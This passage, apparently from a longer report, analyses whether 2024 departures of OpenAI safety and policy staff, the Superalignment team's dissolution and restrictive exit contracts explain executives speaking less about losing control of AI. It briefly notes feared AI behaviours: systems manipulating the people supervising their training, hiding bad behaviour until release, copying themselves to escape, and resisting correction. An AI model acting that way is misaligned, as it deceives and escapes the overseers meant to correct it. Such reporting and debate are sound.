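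Leike said nothing about public messaging. He did not accuse OpenAI's leaders of toning down a statement, giving up on warning the public, or stopping him from doing so, and he did not name Altman. He came closest when he said that OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI", but in the next sentence he asked the company to prepare for those implications, which is a request about work and priorities. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to change the culture themselves.

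The thread is therefore good evidence that safety staff had lost influence over priorities and resources, but it provides no evidence that they had lost influence over what executives said. Leike may have noticed a change in public statements and thought it less important than the shortage of chips. Or there may have been little change to notice yet, since he and Sutskever had published OpenAI's bluntest warning under their own names only ten months earlier.

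### How Altman and Brockman answered

Altman and Brockman replied jointly that OpenAI had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, that it had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely, and that the future would be harder than the past. They expected AI systems to start taking actions on behalf of users, which would need "an enormous amount of foundational work". They said they were willing to delay releases if OpenAI could not meet its safety standard in time.

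They wrote about "catastrophic risks" and "serious risks", but they never used the words superintelligence, alignment or control, and they didn't mention the Superalignment team or the 20% pledge. They came closest to the team's subject when they listed scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people judge AI systems' work, among the hard problems still to solve. Leike's resignation forced them to talk about safety in public, but they did not discuss loss of control.

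Altman and Brockman also used the earlier warnings to defend the company's record. They said it had called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular. Sutskever had signed that call with them a year earlier.

Kahn read the reply as a shift from theoretical work on controlling more powerful future models to testing models under development. Altman and Brockman promised research on "different timescales", so they had not openly abandoned the longer-term work. But in the approach they described, OpenAI would learn about danger mainly by observing the systems it built. A leader who believes in that approach has less reason to give speeches about a hypothetical superintelligence, whether or not the alignment researchers stay.

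In comments collected in *OpenAI Exodus*, Timothy Lee, who was not himself worried about existential risk, asked what Altman now believed. He asked whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, or still thought it was but considered the team's approach wrong or the team badly managed. He also asked whether Altman would give the team's resources to some new effort. The joint reply, which came around the same time or later, doesn't directly answer any of these questions.

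One post supports only limited conclusions. Altman and Brockman were answering a former colleague who had accused them of misplaced priorities, and most executives in that position would list what the company had done well. Altman had also avoided the subject of losing control of AI at the Senate hearing a year earlier.

### Was it integration?

OpenAI said the team's work would now be "more deeply integrated" with its other research, a change that had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread the work of safety or responsibility teams across their organisations, and likewise argued that this was better than isolating it.

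Placing safety researchers in the groups that train models has some merit. A separate safety team has to ask for computing power, and according to most of Kahn's sources, Superalignment's requests failed more often once its best-connected leader was gone. A safety researcher in the group that trains the next model might get access to the model and its chips without asking. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for safety work and a place for it where leaders make decisions. In a mixed group, the person who sets a safety researcher's tasks may also have a product deadline to meet.

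It is unclear when OpenAI decided to disband the team. According to Kahn, after Leike resigned, the company told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team. But it might have started moving projects weeks earlier. If so, its leaders had chosen to break up the team before either Sutskever or Leike announced his exit, and the resignations can't have been the original reason. That would favour the common-cause explanation, in which a change in leaders' priorities comes first.

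OpenAI reassigned the 25 within the company, so it kept most of the people at first. Kahn did not report which groups they joined. Leike said in 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had moved to Superalignment, so there was probably not much of an alignment group elsewhere for them to join.

Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August 2024, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there. He thought people were "individually giving up". This is an estimate from someone who had himself left in protest. It covers more people than the Superalignment team, and some of the roughly 14 who left did so before May. Still, if nearly half of the experts had left, OpenAI could not spread expertise across its research groups.

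Even less is known about the projects. In his resignation thread, Leike said the team had more exciting work coming out soon, and Altman and Brockman's mention of scalable oversight suggests that they wanted some of it to continue. But in their reply, they did not name a successor to Leike or say whether OpenAI still aimed to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus already thought this unlikely. That week, they lowered their estimate of the chance that OpenAI would announce a solution by the end of June 2027 from 5% to 3%.

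OpenAI appears to have moved the team's staff, but there is little evidence that it preserved the team's purpose. Even a successful integration might have led OpenAI's leaders to say less about losing control of AI. Leike and Sutskever could publish a warning in July 2023 because they led a team with a name, a goal and a deadline. Twenty-five researchers spread across several groups might do equally good work, but none would have the same reason or authority to speak for the company about superintelligence.

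The law professor Peter Salib gave a harsher explanation in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He argued that OpenAI was perhaps the best place in the world to work on alignment, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting that work. He rejected the idea that the team had become obsolete, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to other prestigious jobs at OpenAI. He allowed that the company's leaders might honestly have changed their minds about the risk, but still thought it irresponsible to disband the team less than a year after describing the problem it worked on as a threat to humanity.

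The weak point in Salib's argument is the claim that nothing else could explain the departures. Leike soon joined Anthropic, where he could continue the same kind of research, an alternative that Salib largely overlooks. Sutskever had helped to remove the chief executive and then lost his board seat, which would make most people's jobs difficult regardless of what the company thought about alignment.

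Salib wrote that companies with very dangerous products tend to obscure the danger once they might be held accountable, and that OpenAI had been unusual in admitting it. He suggested that OpenAI might now be starting to behave like any other company because it had many more users and a soaring valuation, and faced the threat of regulation. Those pressures would have encouraged its leaders to say less about losing control of AI even if Sutskever and Leike had stayed.

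## May to December 2024: more departures and the contracts that restrained leavers

On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained why he had resigned, the news site Vox revealed one reason why earlier leavers had said so little. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a contract that banned them from admitting it existed and from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Willison (2024) quoted the key passage the same day, including Vox's estimate that the equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

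### How the contracts worked

Tech workers often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, as Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024) explained. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could sell their equity only when it organised a sale. To keep the equity after leaving, they had to sign a "general release" within 60 days, which normally means a waiver of legal claims. Even an employee who read the rules closely would therefore have had little reason to worry.

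Besides the waiver, the document they received on leaving contained a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company), a promise not to recruit former colleagues, and a secrecy clause that covered the document itself. In return, OpenAI offered only equity that the leaver had already earned.

In two cases Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. One former employee refused to sign the first version and looked for a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future share sales, which would have left him unable to turn his shares into money.

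Altman apologised on 18 May in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Vox then published documents showing that Altman had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, and that Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took this to suggest that Altman did know. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, because chief executives sign many papers drafted by lawyers, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

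Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, so OpenAI already had it when Altman, Sutskever and Leike published their warnings in 2023. The company did not write it to keep the superalignment dispute quiet, and the provision alone can't explain why executives later said less about losing control of AI.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and never cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from their existing non-disparagement promises, unless OpenAI had agreed not to criticise them either. Staff were still bound by the confidentiality agreements they had signed on joining, and OpenAI still decided who could take part in sales of equity.

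Kokotajlo is the best-known person who refused to sign. In an online discussion that simeon_c started, he said that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. TIME put its value at about $2 million. He wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He kept the equity in the end, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

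### What a leaver's silence is worth

The silence of people who left OpenAI quietly before late May 2024 is not evidence that they were happy with the company, though they may have been. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all leavers are unhappy about safety and that 60% of the unhappy ones would normally say so. If a leaver stays silent, the chance that they are unhappy then falls from 50% to about 29%. But if a contract silences everybody, the chance stays at 50%, because happy and unhappy leavers behave the same way.

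Saunders explained his resignation only months later, so a leaver's silence could be misleading. Other leavers had complaints too. Marcus wrote in *Scoop* that he had spoken, almost entirely off the record, to three people who had left OpenAI since November 2023. They told him that the company had broken promises, and that they no longer trusted Altman or its commitment to safety. Marcus was already a critic of the AI industry, so unhappy leavers may have been more likely to approach him than contented ones.

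Praise from this period is little better evidence of leavers' views than silence. Sutskever published his admiring farewell post three days before the Vox article. Leike criticised the company while the old terms were still in place, so they did not stop everyone from speaking out.

The contracts may also have weakened the bargaining position of staff who never left. In the earlier invented example, adding a blunt paragraph about loss of control did a leader 2 units of harm and losing a respected researcher did 10, so the leader did better to add the paragraph. If the contract keeps the researcher quiet and so reduces the harm from 10 units to 1, the leader does better to refuse the paragraph and accept the resignation. But this would also have been true in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders were publishing blunt paragraphs anyway.

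### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who was still there and had previously worked at Anthropic. Three prominent computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. All four current OpenAI employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously, even though OpenAI had withdrawn its threat about equity less than two weeks earlier.

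The signatories wrote that the risks of AI included deeper inequality, misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous AI that might end in human extinction. They pointed out that AI companies had acknowledged these risks themselves. The companies knew far more about their systems than they had to tell anyone, so the public depended on employees to speak up. But ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

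- stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and stop using people's equity to punish such criticism;
- create an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- let staff raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

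OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The last demand went furthest, although the signatories accepted that people should first use a proper anonymous channel once one existed.

The signatories wanted to be able to warn the public themselves, and they did not demand that executives do so more often. They may have stopped expecting warnings from their leaders, but employees could reasonably want the same protection even if their chief executive talked about extinction every week.

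OpenAI answered that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems", according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Platformer noted that the letter came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation was that some employees believed Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements might have prevented the group from saying more. That is plausible, but Platformer could just as easily have offered this explanation if the group had nothing more to reveal.

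In July, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to act against OpenAI's agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, raised the same concern in a letter to Altman on 1 August.

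Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025, but Congress had still not passed it when Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues reviewed it in July 2026 (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026). The bill would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or a serious danger to the public, and would bar employers from enforcing secrecy agreements against them for doing so. It would not protect those who go to the press, and someone reporting a danger might also have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. In the meantime, AI staff rely on a patchwork of state laws and of statutes written for other industries.

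### Why people left

Several more people who worked on safety or AI policy left OpenAI in the autumn. The table lists their reasons alongside those of Saunders and Kokotajlo, who resigned before Leike but explained why more fully afterwards.

| Who | Work at OpenAI | Left in 2024 | Main reason given | Is misalignment part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Alignment research | February | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI | Yes, among other dangers |
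| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | April | Lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI | Partly |
| Miles Brundage | Policy and AGI readiness | October | Freedom to publish, independence and other research | No |
| Lilian Weng | Safety of released models | November | Wanted something new after seven years | No |
| Richard Ngo | Governance | November | Harder to trust that his work would do good | Not directly |
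| Rosie Campbell | Policy and AGI readiness | November | No place left for her kind of work | Partly |

Of the researchers who left, Saunders gave the reasons closest to a concern about misalignment. He told the Senate that nobody knows how to make sure AGI is safe and controlled. He feared that future systems would manipulate the people supervising their training or hide bad behaviour until after release. He was also worried about cyberattacks, biological weapons and hurried testing. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reported a simpler explanation from a podcast, in which Saunders said he hadn't wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI".

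Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, according to The Decoder. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts began before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Three directors who cared about AGI safety then lost their seats, and "that sort of sealed the deal", he said. He thought Altman and Brockman had been gathering power since then, while people who worked mainly on AGI safety had been losing influence. He admitted that he could not see what was going on behind the scenes.

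In August, the two men wrote to California's leaders in support of SB 1047, a state AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly". They quoted Altman's "lights out for all of us" remark to support their case, and accused him of calling for regulation but opposing it once there was a real bill. They complained that his actions did not match his warnings, but did not say he had stopped giving them.

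### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Brundage's exit matters more to the departure explanation than his reasons for leaving would suggest. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thanked him and five others in *Governance of superintelligence*, so he had at least seen one of the main 2023 warnings before it came out. By October 2024 his job was to advise OpenAI's executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI.

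In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage gave several related reasons for leaving and did not say which was most important. He wanted more time and freedom to publish. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from someone with a financial interest in an AI company. He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do.

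Fortune reported that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could publish. In his own, milder account, he accepted that a company needs some publication rules and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's. But he said OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he cared about.

Brundage's remark that he had already given his advice may have been a polite complaint. AI was changing quickly, so an adviser whom executives listened to would presumably have had something new to tell them every few months. But he also praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture and still encouraged most people to work there. He wrote this after OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement clause, so his praise deserves more weight than Sutskever's did in May.

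He also wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, they still held this worrying view in October 2024, whatever they said in public, and his departure would not have changed it. His departure could, however, have changed how often someone reminded them of it. Some colleagues told him they were sad to lose a person who was often willing to raise concerns.

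OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Brundage was also helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Joshua Achiam was building. OpenAI had now broken up two teams focused on AGI in a little over five months, though the two did quite different work. The Superalignment team ran experiments on controlling future systems, whereas Brundage's teams had started OpenAI's use of outside testers and led work on its first system cards, the reports that describe a new model's risks.

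Campbell left about a month later and gave the closure as a reason. The earlier departure and this reorganisation led directly to hers. She had worked at OpenAI for almost three and a half years, on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and rules for AI agents, and told colleagues she could no longer see a place to continue. Changes over the previous year had also unsettled her. She asked those who stayed to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety would not be enough for much more powerful systems, which is close to what Leike and Sutskever wrote in 2023.

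Ngo resigned between the two. According to Data Center Dynamics, his decision had "no single main driver", but he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which included Altman's dismissal and return. In Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he said he had gradually realised how hard it was to contribute to the part of OpenAI's mission about AGI going well. His reasons amount to a loss of trust in the company, which could come from worries about misalignment, its leaders, or both.

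Steven Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems, announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025. In a post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He described a trap in which even a company that wants to develop AGI responsibly has to worry about competitors that cut corners. This competition affects every AI company, including those that keep their safety staff, so Adler's reason fits the common-cause explanation better than one based on who left OpenAI.

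Of the people in the table, only Saunders did alignment research as his main job. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Kokotajlo worked on policy or governance, which is closer to writing public statements. If OpenAI's executives became quieter because the people who advised them had left, the autumn departures could have mattered as much as the end of the Superalignment team in May.

### Did half of the AGI safety staff leave?

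In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that he estimated the number of AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, which means about 47% had left.

The number of leavers is believable. Goldman named eight: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Sutskever, Leike, Saunders, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov and Kokotajlo himself had also gone, which makes 14, though Kokotajlo may have had a slightly different list in mind. Seven of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left by August, which is a separate check on a smaller group.

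The figure of 30 is harder to check, because Kokotajlo gave no list and "AGI safety" is a vague category. OpenAI also employed people to stop its current models from producing abuse or helping with weapons. If 100 people there worked on safety of every kind, for example, the same 14 exits would be 14% of them. Kokotajlo's count therefore doesn't show that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left, but it is more useful here than a broader count because it covers the people most likely to press executives about losing control of AI.

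Some of the 14 would have left anyway. Of 29 OpenAI employees who wrote four papers with Brundage in 2019 and 2020, only about five were still there in October 2024, a loss of roughly 30% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about six people between January and August. Fourteen is more than twice as many, and would be normal only if turnover were about 60% a year. The comparison also favors OpenAI, because the departures of Anthropic founders after 2020 raised the 30% rate.

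A high rate of departures does not explain why people left. Kokotajlo suspected that most shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for everyone. Aschenbrenner did not choose to leave. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some of the Superalignment researchers who remained had joined teams where they could do similar work.

OpenAI did not reply to Goldman before the article came out. A day later, a spokesperson repeated that the company was proud of its record on safety, said it believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk", and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial. The spokesperson did not dispute Kokotajlo's numbers or offer others. OpenAI had also set up a board committee on safety and security in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Those steps strengthened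 the board's oversight of safety but did not replace the researchers who had left.

Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 by October 2024. The table below combines those totals with Kokotajlo's estimate, on the assumption that OpenAI hired nobody new for AGI safety.

| | AGI safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 30 | 770 | 3.9% |
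| Autumn 2024, if nobody had left | 30 | 1,700 | 1.8% |
| Autumn 2024, after the departures | 16 | 1,700 | 0.9% |

Growth alone would have cut the AGI safety group's share of OpenAI's staff by more than half, and the departures cut the remaining share by nearly half. To keep the group's share constant, OpenAI would have needed about 66 people on AGI safety by the autumn.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on "what the majority thinks" and on "the incentives that the people are under", so the share might matter. If he was right, hiring about 900 people, most of them for other work, would have weakened the AGI safety researchers' position about as much as the resignations did. That hiring was part of the commercial expansion that Leike and Kokotajlo complained about, so it could have helped cause both the departures and any change in what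 executives said.

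## June 2024 to December 2025: who spoke for OpenAI after the departures

By the end of 2024, most of the people at OpenAI who could get a warning about losing control of AI into a public statement were new to their jobs. If the departures made executives quieter about this risk, the successors presumably cared less about it than the people they replaced, or had less influence over what Altman said.

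| Role | Earlier holder | Successor | Successor's main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever | Jakub Pachocki, from 14 May 2024 | Leading research |
| Director with an interest in AI safety | Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, until November 2023 | Zico Kolter, from 8 August 2024 | Chairing the board's safety committee |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, until July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, until about March 2025, then several teams | Tracking catastrophic risks |
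| Head of economic research | Pamela Mishkin, in Miles Brundage's group | Ronnie Chatterji, from late 2024 | Studying AI's effects on the economy, under Chris Lehane |

### The successors

Pachocki had worked at OpenAI since 2017. In announcing his promotion, OpenAI (2024) credited him with leading the development of GPT-4 and helping refocus the company on scaling up deep learning, the method behind its language models. The announcement lists no alignment work, although he had advised the weak-to-strong researchers. OpenAI did not say that he would take over Sutskever's focus on aligning superintelligence. Pachocki showed concern about the danger in 2026, when he called publicly for limits on AI development. But in 2024 OpenAI replaced a chief scientist who had signed three of its five main warnings in 2023 with one known for making models more capable.

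On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike explained his resignation, the board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, according to OpenAI (2024), so he was helping to advise the board on his own management. Pachocki, Mądry and three other senior employees were also members. In September, Altman, the board's chair Bret Taylor and several of the company's experts left the committee, TIME reported, and Kolter became its chair. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described it as an independent board committee that would oversee how the company developed and released models. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the committee could now delay a launch, where before it could only make recommendations.

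Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI (2024) said he would bring "expertise in AI safety and alignment" to the board. So the board did have a member who understood the problem Leike and Sutskever had worked on. But his committee oversees models, whereas Toner and McCauley had commented on a draft of one of Altman's essays. When Altman left the committee, it became more independent, but Kolter lost one regular chance to press him about losing control of AI.

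Kolter's position became stronger in October 2025, when regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure, according to Fortune (2025). He told the Associated Press that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here", and that his committee dealt with every kind of safety and security problem in widely used AI. Those problems range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. He still counted existential risk among the committee's concerns, but a committee with so many subjects has less time for each.

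The Preparedness team changed leaders more often. Formed in late 2023, it tracked catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and model autonomy. Autonomy is the closest of these to loss of control. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's leader, Mądry, an MIT professor, to work on AI reasoning without announcing the change. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Candela replaced Mądry, and a younger colleague, Tejal Patwardhan, managed the team day to day.

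In April 2025 Candela wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a team that applied AI to healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had spread preparedness work over several teams and put a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of governance. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, had led the group for two months. Its leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. But a leader who changes every year has little time to build standing with the chief executive. Kahn's sources thought that Sutskever's standing had won the Superalignment team its arguments over chips.

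Safety staff still contributed to technical documents. An OpenAI spokesperson said Candela had been "really closely involved" in preparing the second version of the company's Preparedness Framework, which came out the day after his LinkedIn post. Steven Adler, the former safety researcher, was "overall happy" with the update but pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped an earlier promise to test versions of its models that it had trained further in dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

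Employees also found it hard to keep track of such promises, which would make it hard to quote them back to executives. One former employee wrote to Obsolete that they "could never really tell what we had promised" and that OpenAI kept details of its safety procedures in separate groups.

Lehane's background was the furthest from alignment research. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he earned a reputation as a "master of disaster" when he worked for President Bill Clinton, and later worked for Airbnb and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. By late 2025 he was OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Someone in that job would normally help prepare a chief executive for Congress, and a specialist in damage control has little reason to volunteer a paragraph about AI escaping human control. This is only an inference from his job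 and career, because Altman's 2025 testimony lists no drafter or editor.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, at a hearing whose title began "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) reported that it was his first appearance before Congress since May 2023 and that most of the lawmakers were friendly and deferential.

Altman (2025) told the senators in *Testimony of Sam Altman* that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. Three sentences, about 40 of roughly 1,200 words, dealt with the dangers. He wrote that AGI had to be safe and that its capabilities would create "new risk areas", which he did not name. He said OpenAI therefore tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. When he wrote that "the stakes could not be higher", he was referring to whether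 American AI would prevail over an authoritarian version.

His written testimony in 2023 covered subjects such as privacy and children's safety, and mentioned an outside test of GPT-4's autonomy. His 2025 testimony included none of this. The departures of alignment researchers might explain why he stopped mentioning the autonomy test, but they probably don't explain why he left out privacy and children's safety, which those researchers never worked on. Something seems to have made OpenAI less willing to discuss harm of any kind in front of this committee.

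Altman put his written statement aside, saying that the chairman, Ted Cruz, had inspired him to "deviate from script" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). He described staying up all night with a computer in his parents' attic in St. Louis, and said he hoped a child in the same room was now using ChatGPT. If his former colleagues had persuaded him that the danger of losing control of AI was urgent, he could have raised it here unprompted. But an opening statement to a friendly committee is poor evidence of a person's deepest worries.

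Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator, came close to the subject of losing control of AI when he joked that he slept better about Terminator and Skynet (a film's killer robot and the AI that sends it) now that he knew the witnesses were "behind the wheel". He then asked each witness what the government should do to win the race, in five words or fewer. Altman asked for "supply chain-sensitive policy". He had passed up a similar chance to raise loss of control in 2023, when Senator Blumenthal asked him about his biggest nightmare.

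Altman's position on government regulation had changed much more. In 2023 he had asked for a licensing agency. In 2025 he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to have their systems vetted before release, Lima-Strong reported. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards. The witnesses from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data centre company CoreWeave all said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He accepted that there should be "some guardrails".

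This reversal does not prove that Altman was less worried about losing control of AI, since someone can have that fear and still think a particular rule would do more harm than good. But his clearest remark about loss of control in 2023, that a model might copy itself and escape, was an example of what regulators should test for. He no longer needed that example once he stopped asking for a regulator.

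The audience had also changed. In 2023 the senators wanted to hear about dangers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened the hearing by attacking "busybody bureaucracy" and complained that many people in the industry had foolishly supported it. Even two Senate appearances are therefore not fully comparable.

Altman also had to answer written questions after the hearing. One question was whether AI needed guardrails against harmful use. The reply was that it did, and that OpenAI had usage policies "designed to protect against potential harms". The next question was what the company was doing about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. The reply repeated the sentence about usage policies. Other replies referred senators to the Preparedness Framework and to OpenAI's work with the US AI Safety Institute. The replies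 appear under Altman's name, but they use "we" throughout, and their stock phrases read like the work of policy staff.

### Two essays about superintelligence

Altman's essays are better evidence of what he himself wanted to say. He published "The Intelligence Age" on his own site on 23 September 2024, four months after Sutskever and Leike resigned. He wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, according to Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think*. Three thousand days from the essay's publication would be December 2032.

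Reporters picked out economic and political dangers from the essay. Altman warned that if chips and energy stayed scarce, countries might go to war over AI and it might become a tool for rich people, according to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He also expected disruption to jobs. In all of these scenarios, people still control the AI. SiliconANGLE (2024) quoted his conclusion that the story would not be "entirely positive", but that the benefits were great enough that people had to work out how to handle the risks. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, 19 months earlier, he had warned that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world.

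Brundage was still advising OpenAI's executives when "The Intelligence Age" came out, and Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell resigned after he did. Their resignations therefore cannot have caused the essay's milder list of dangers.

Nine months later, alignment was back. Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence. He described the use of AI to speed up AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He then suggested what to do, in order:

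1. "Solve the alignment problem", by which he meant being able to guarantee that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want in the long term.
2. Make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country control too much of it.

More than a year after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, the company's chief executive still described alignment as unsolved and put it first. This is the best evidence from the period against the claim that he had dropped the subject.

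But Altman described a milder alignment problem. His example of a misaligned system was a social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting something in their brains that overrides their long-term preferences. Feeds may do a lot of damage, but the companies that run them can switch them off. He also warned that even a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system, which is a worry about ChatGPT's reach. He did not discuss AI systems that resist correction, or mention disempowerment or extinction. Leike and Sutskever had written in 2023 that OpenAI had no way to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue". Altman wrote that most of the path was now lit and that "the dark areas are receding fast". He did not say what should happen if superintelligence arrives before anyone has completed the first step.

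In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". This seems a fair description of Altman's tone, but it is less fair to his numbered list, because a writer who only wanted to reassure people could have left alignment out.

Altman thanked nobody at the end of "The Gentle Singularity." In February 2023 he had thanked ten reviewers by name, most of whom worked outside OpenAI. He could still have sent those outside reviewers a draft after the resignations, and he may have done so without mentioning it. If he did not, he chose to consult fewer critics, and the resignations did not force him to.

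Altman left alignment out of his Senate testimony, but about a month later he put it at the top of his list in "The Gentle Singularity". He had much the same colleagues on both dates, so turnover among safety staff cannot explain the difference. The change of audience can. The difference would also make sense if policy staff prepared the testimony and Altman wrote the essay himself.

OpenAI had other reasons to talk less about danger. In his testimony Altman described a contest between American AI "built on democratic values" and an authoritarian rival. An executive who wants the government's help to move faster than China has little to gain from emphasizing the risks of speed. The company also needed money. It was raising funds at a reported valuation of $150 billion in the month when "The Intelligence Age" came out, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Bestows Independent Oversight on Safety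 Committee* (2024), and by 2025 it was a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres. It was also resisting regulation. Brockman became one of the top backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that treats most AI safety rules as obstacles to innovation, Gizmodo reported. He had co-signed OpenAI's call for an international inspection authority in 2023, so at least one of the original signers seems to have changed his position on regulation considerably while staying at the company.

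### Disputes over what staff could publish

Some of the former employees complained directly about what OpenAI published, and their complaints are more relevant than guesses based on dates and job titles.

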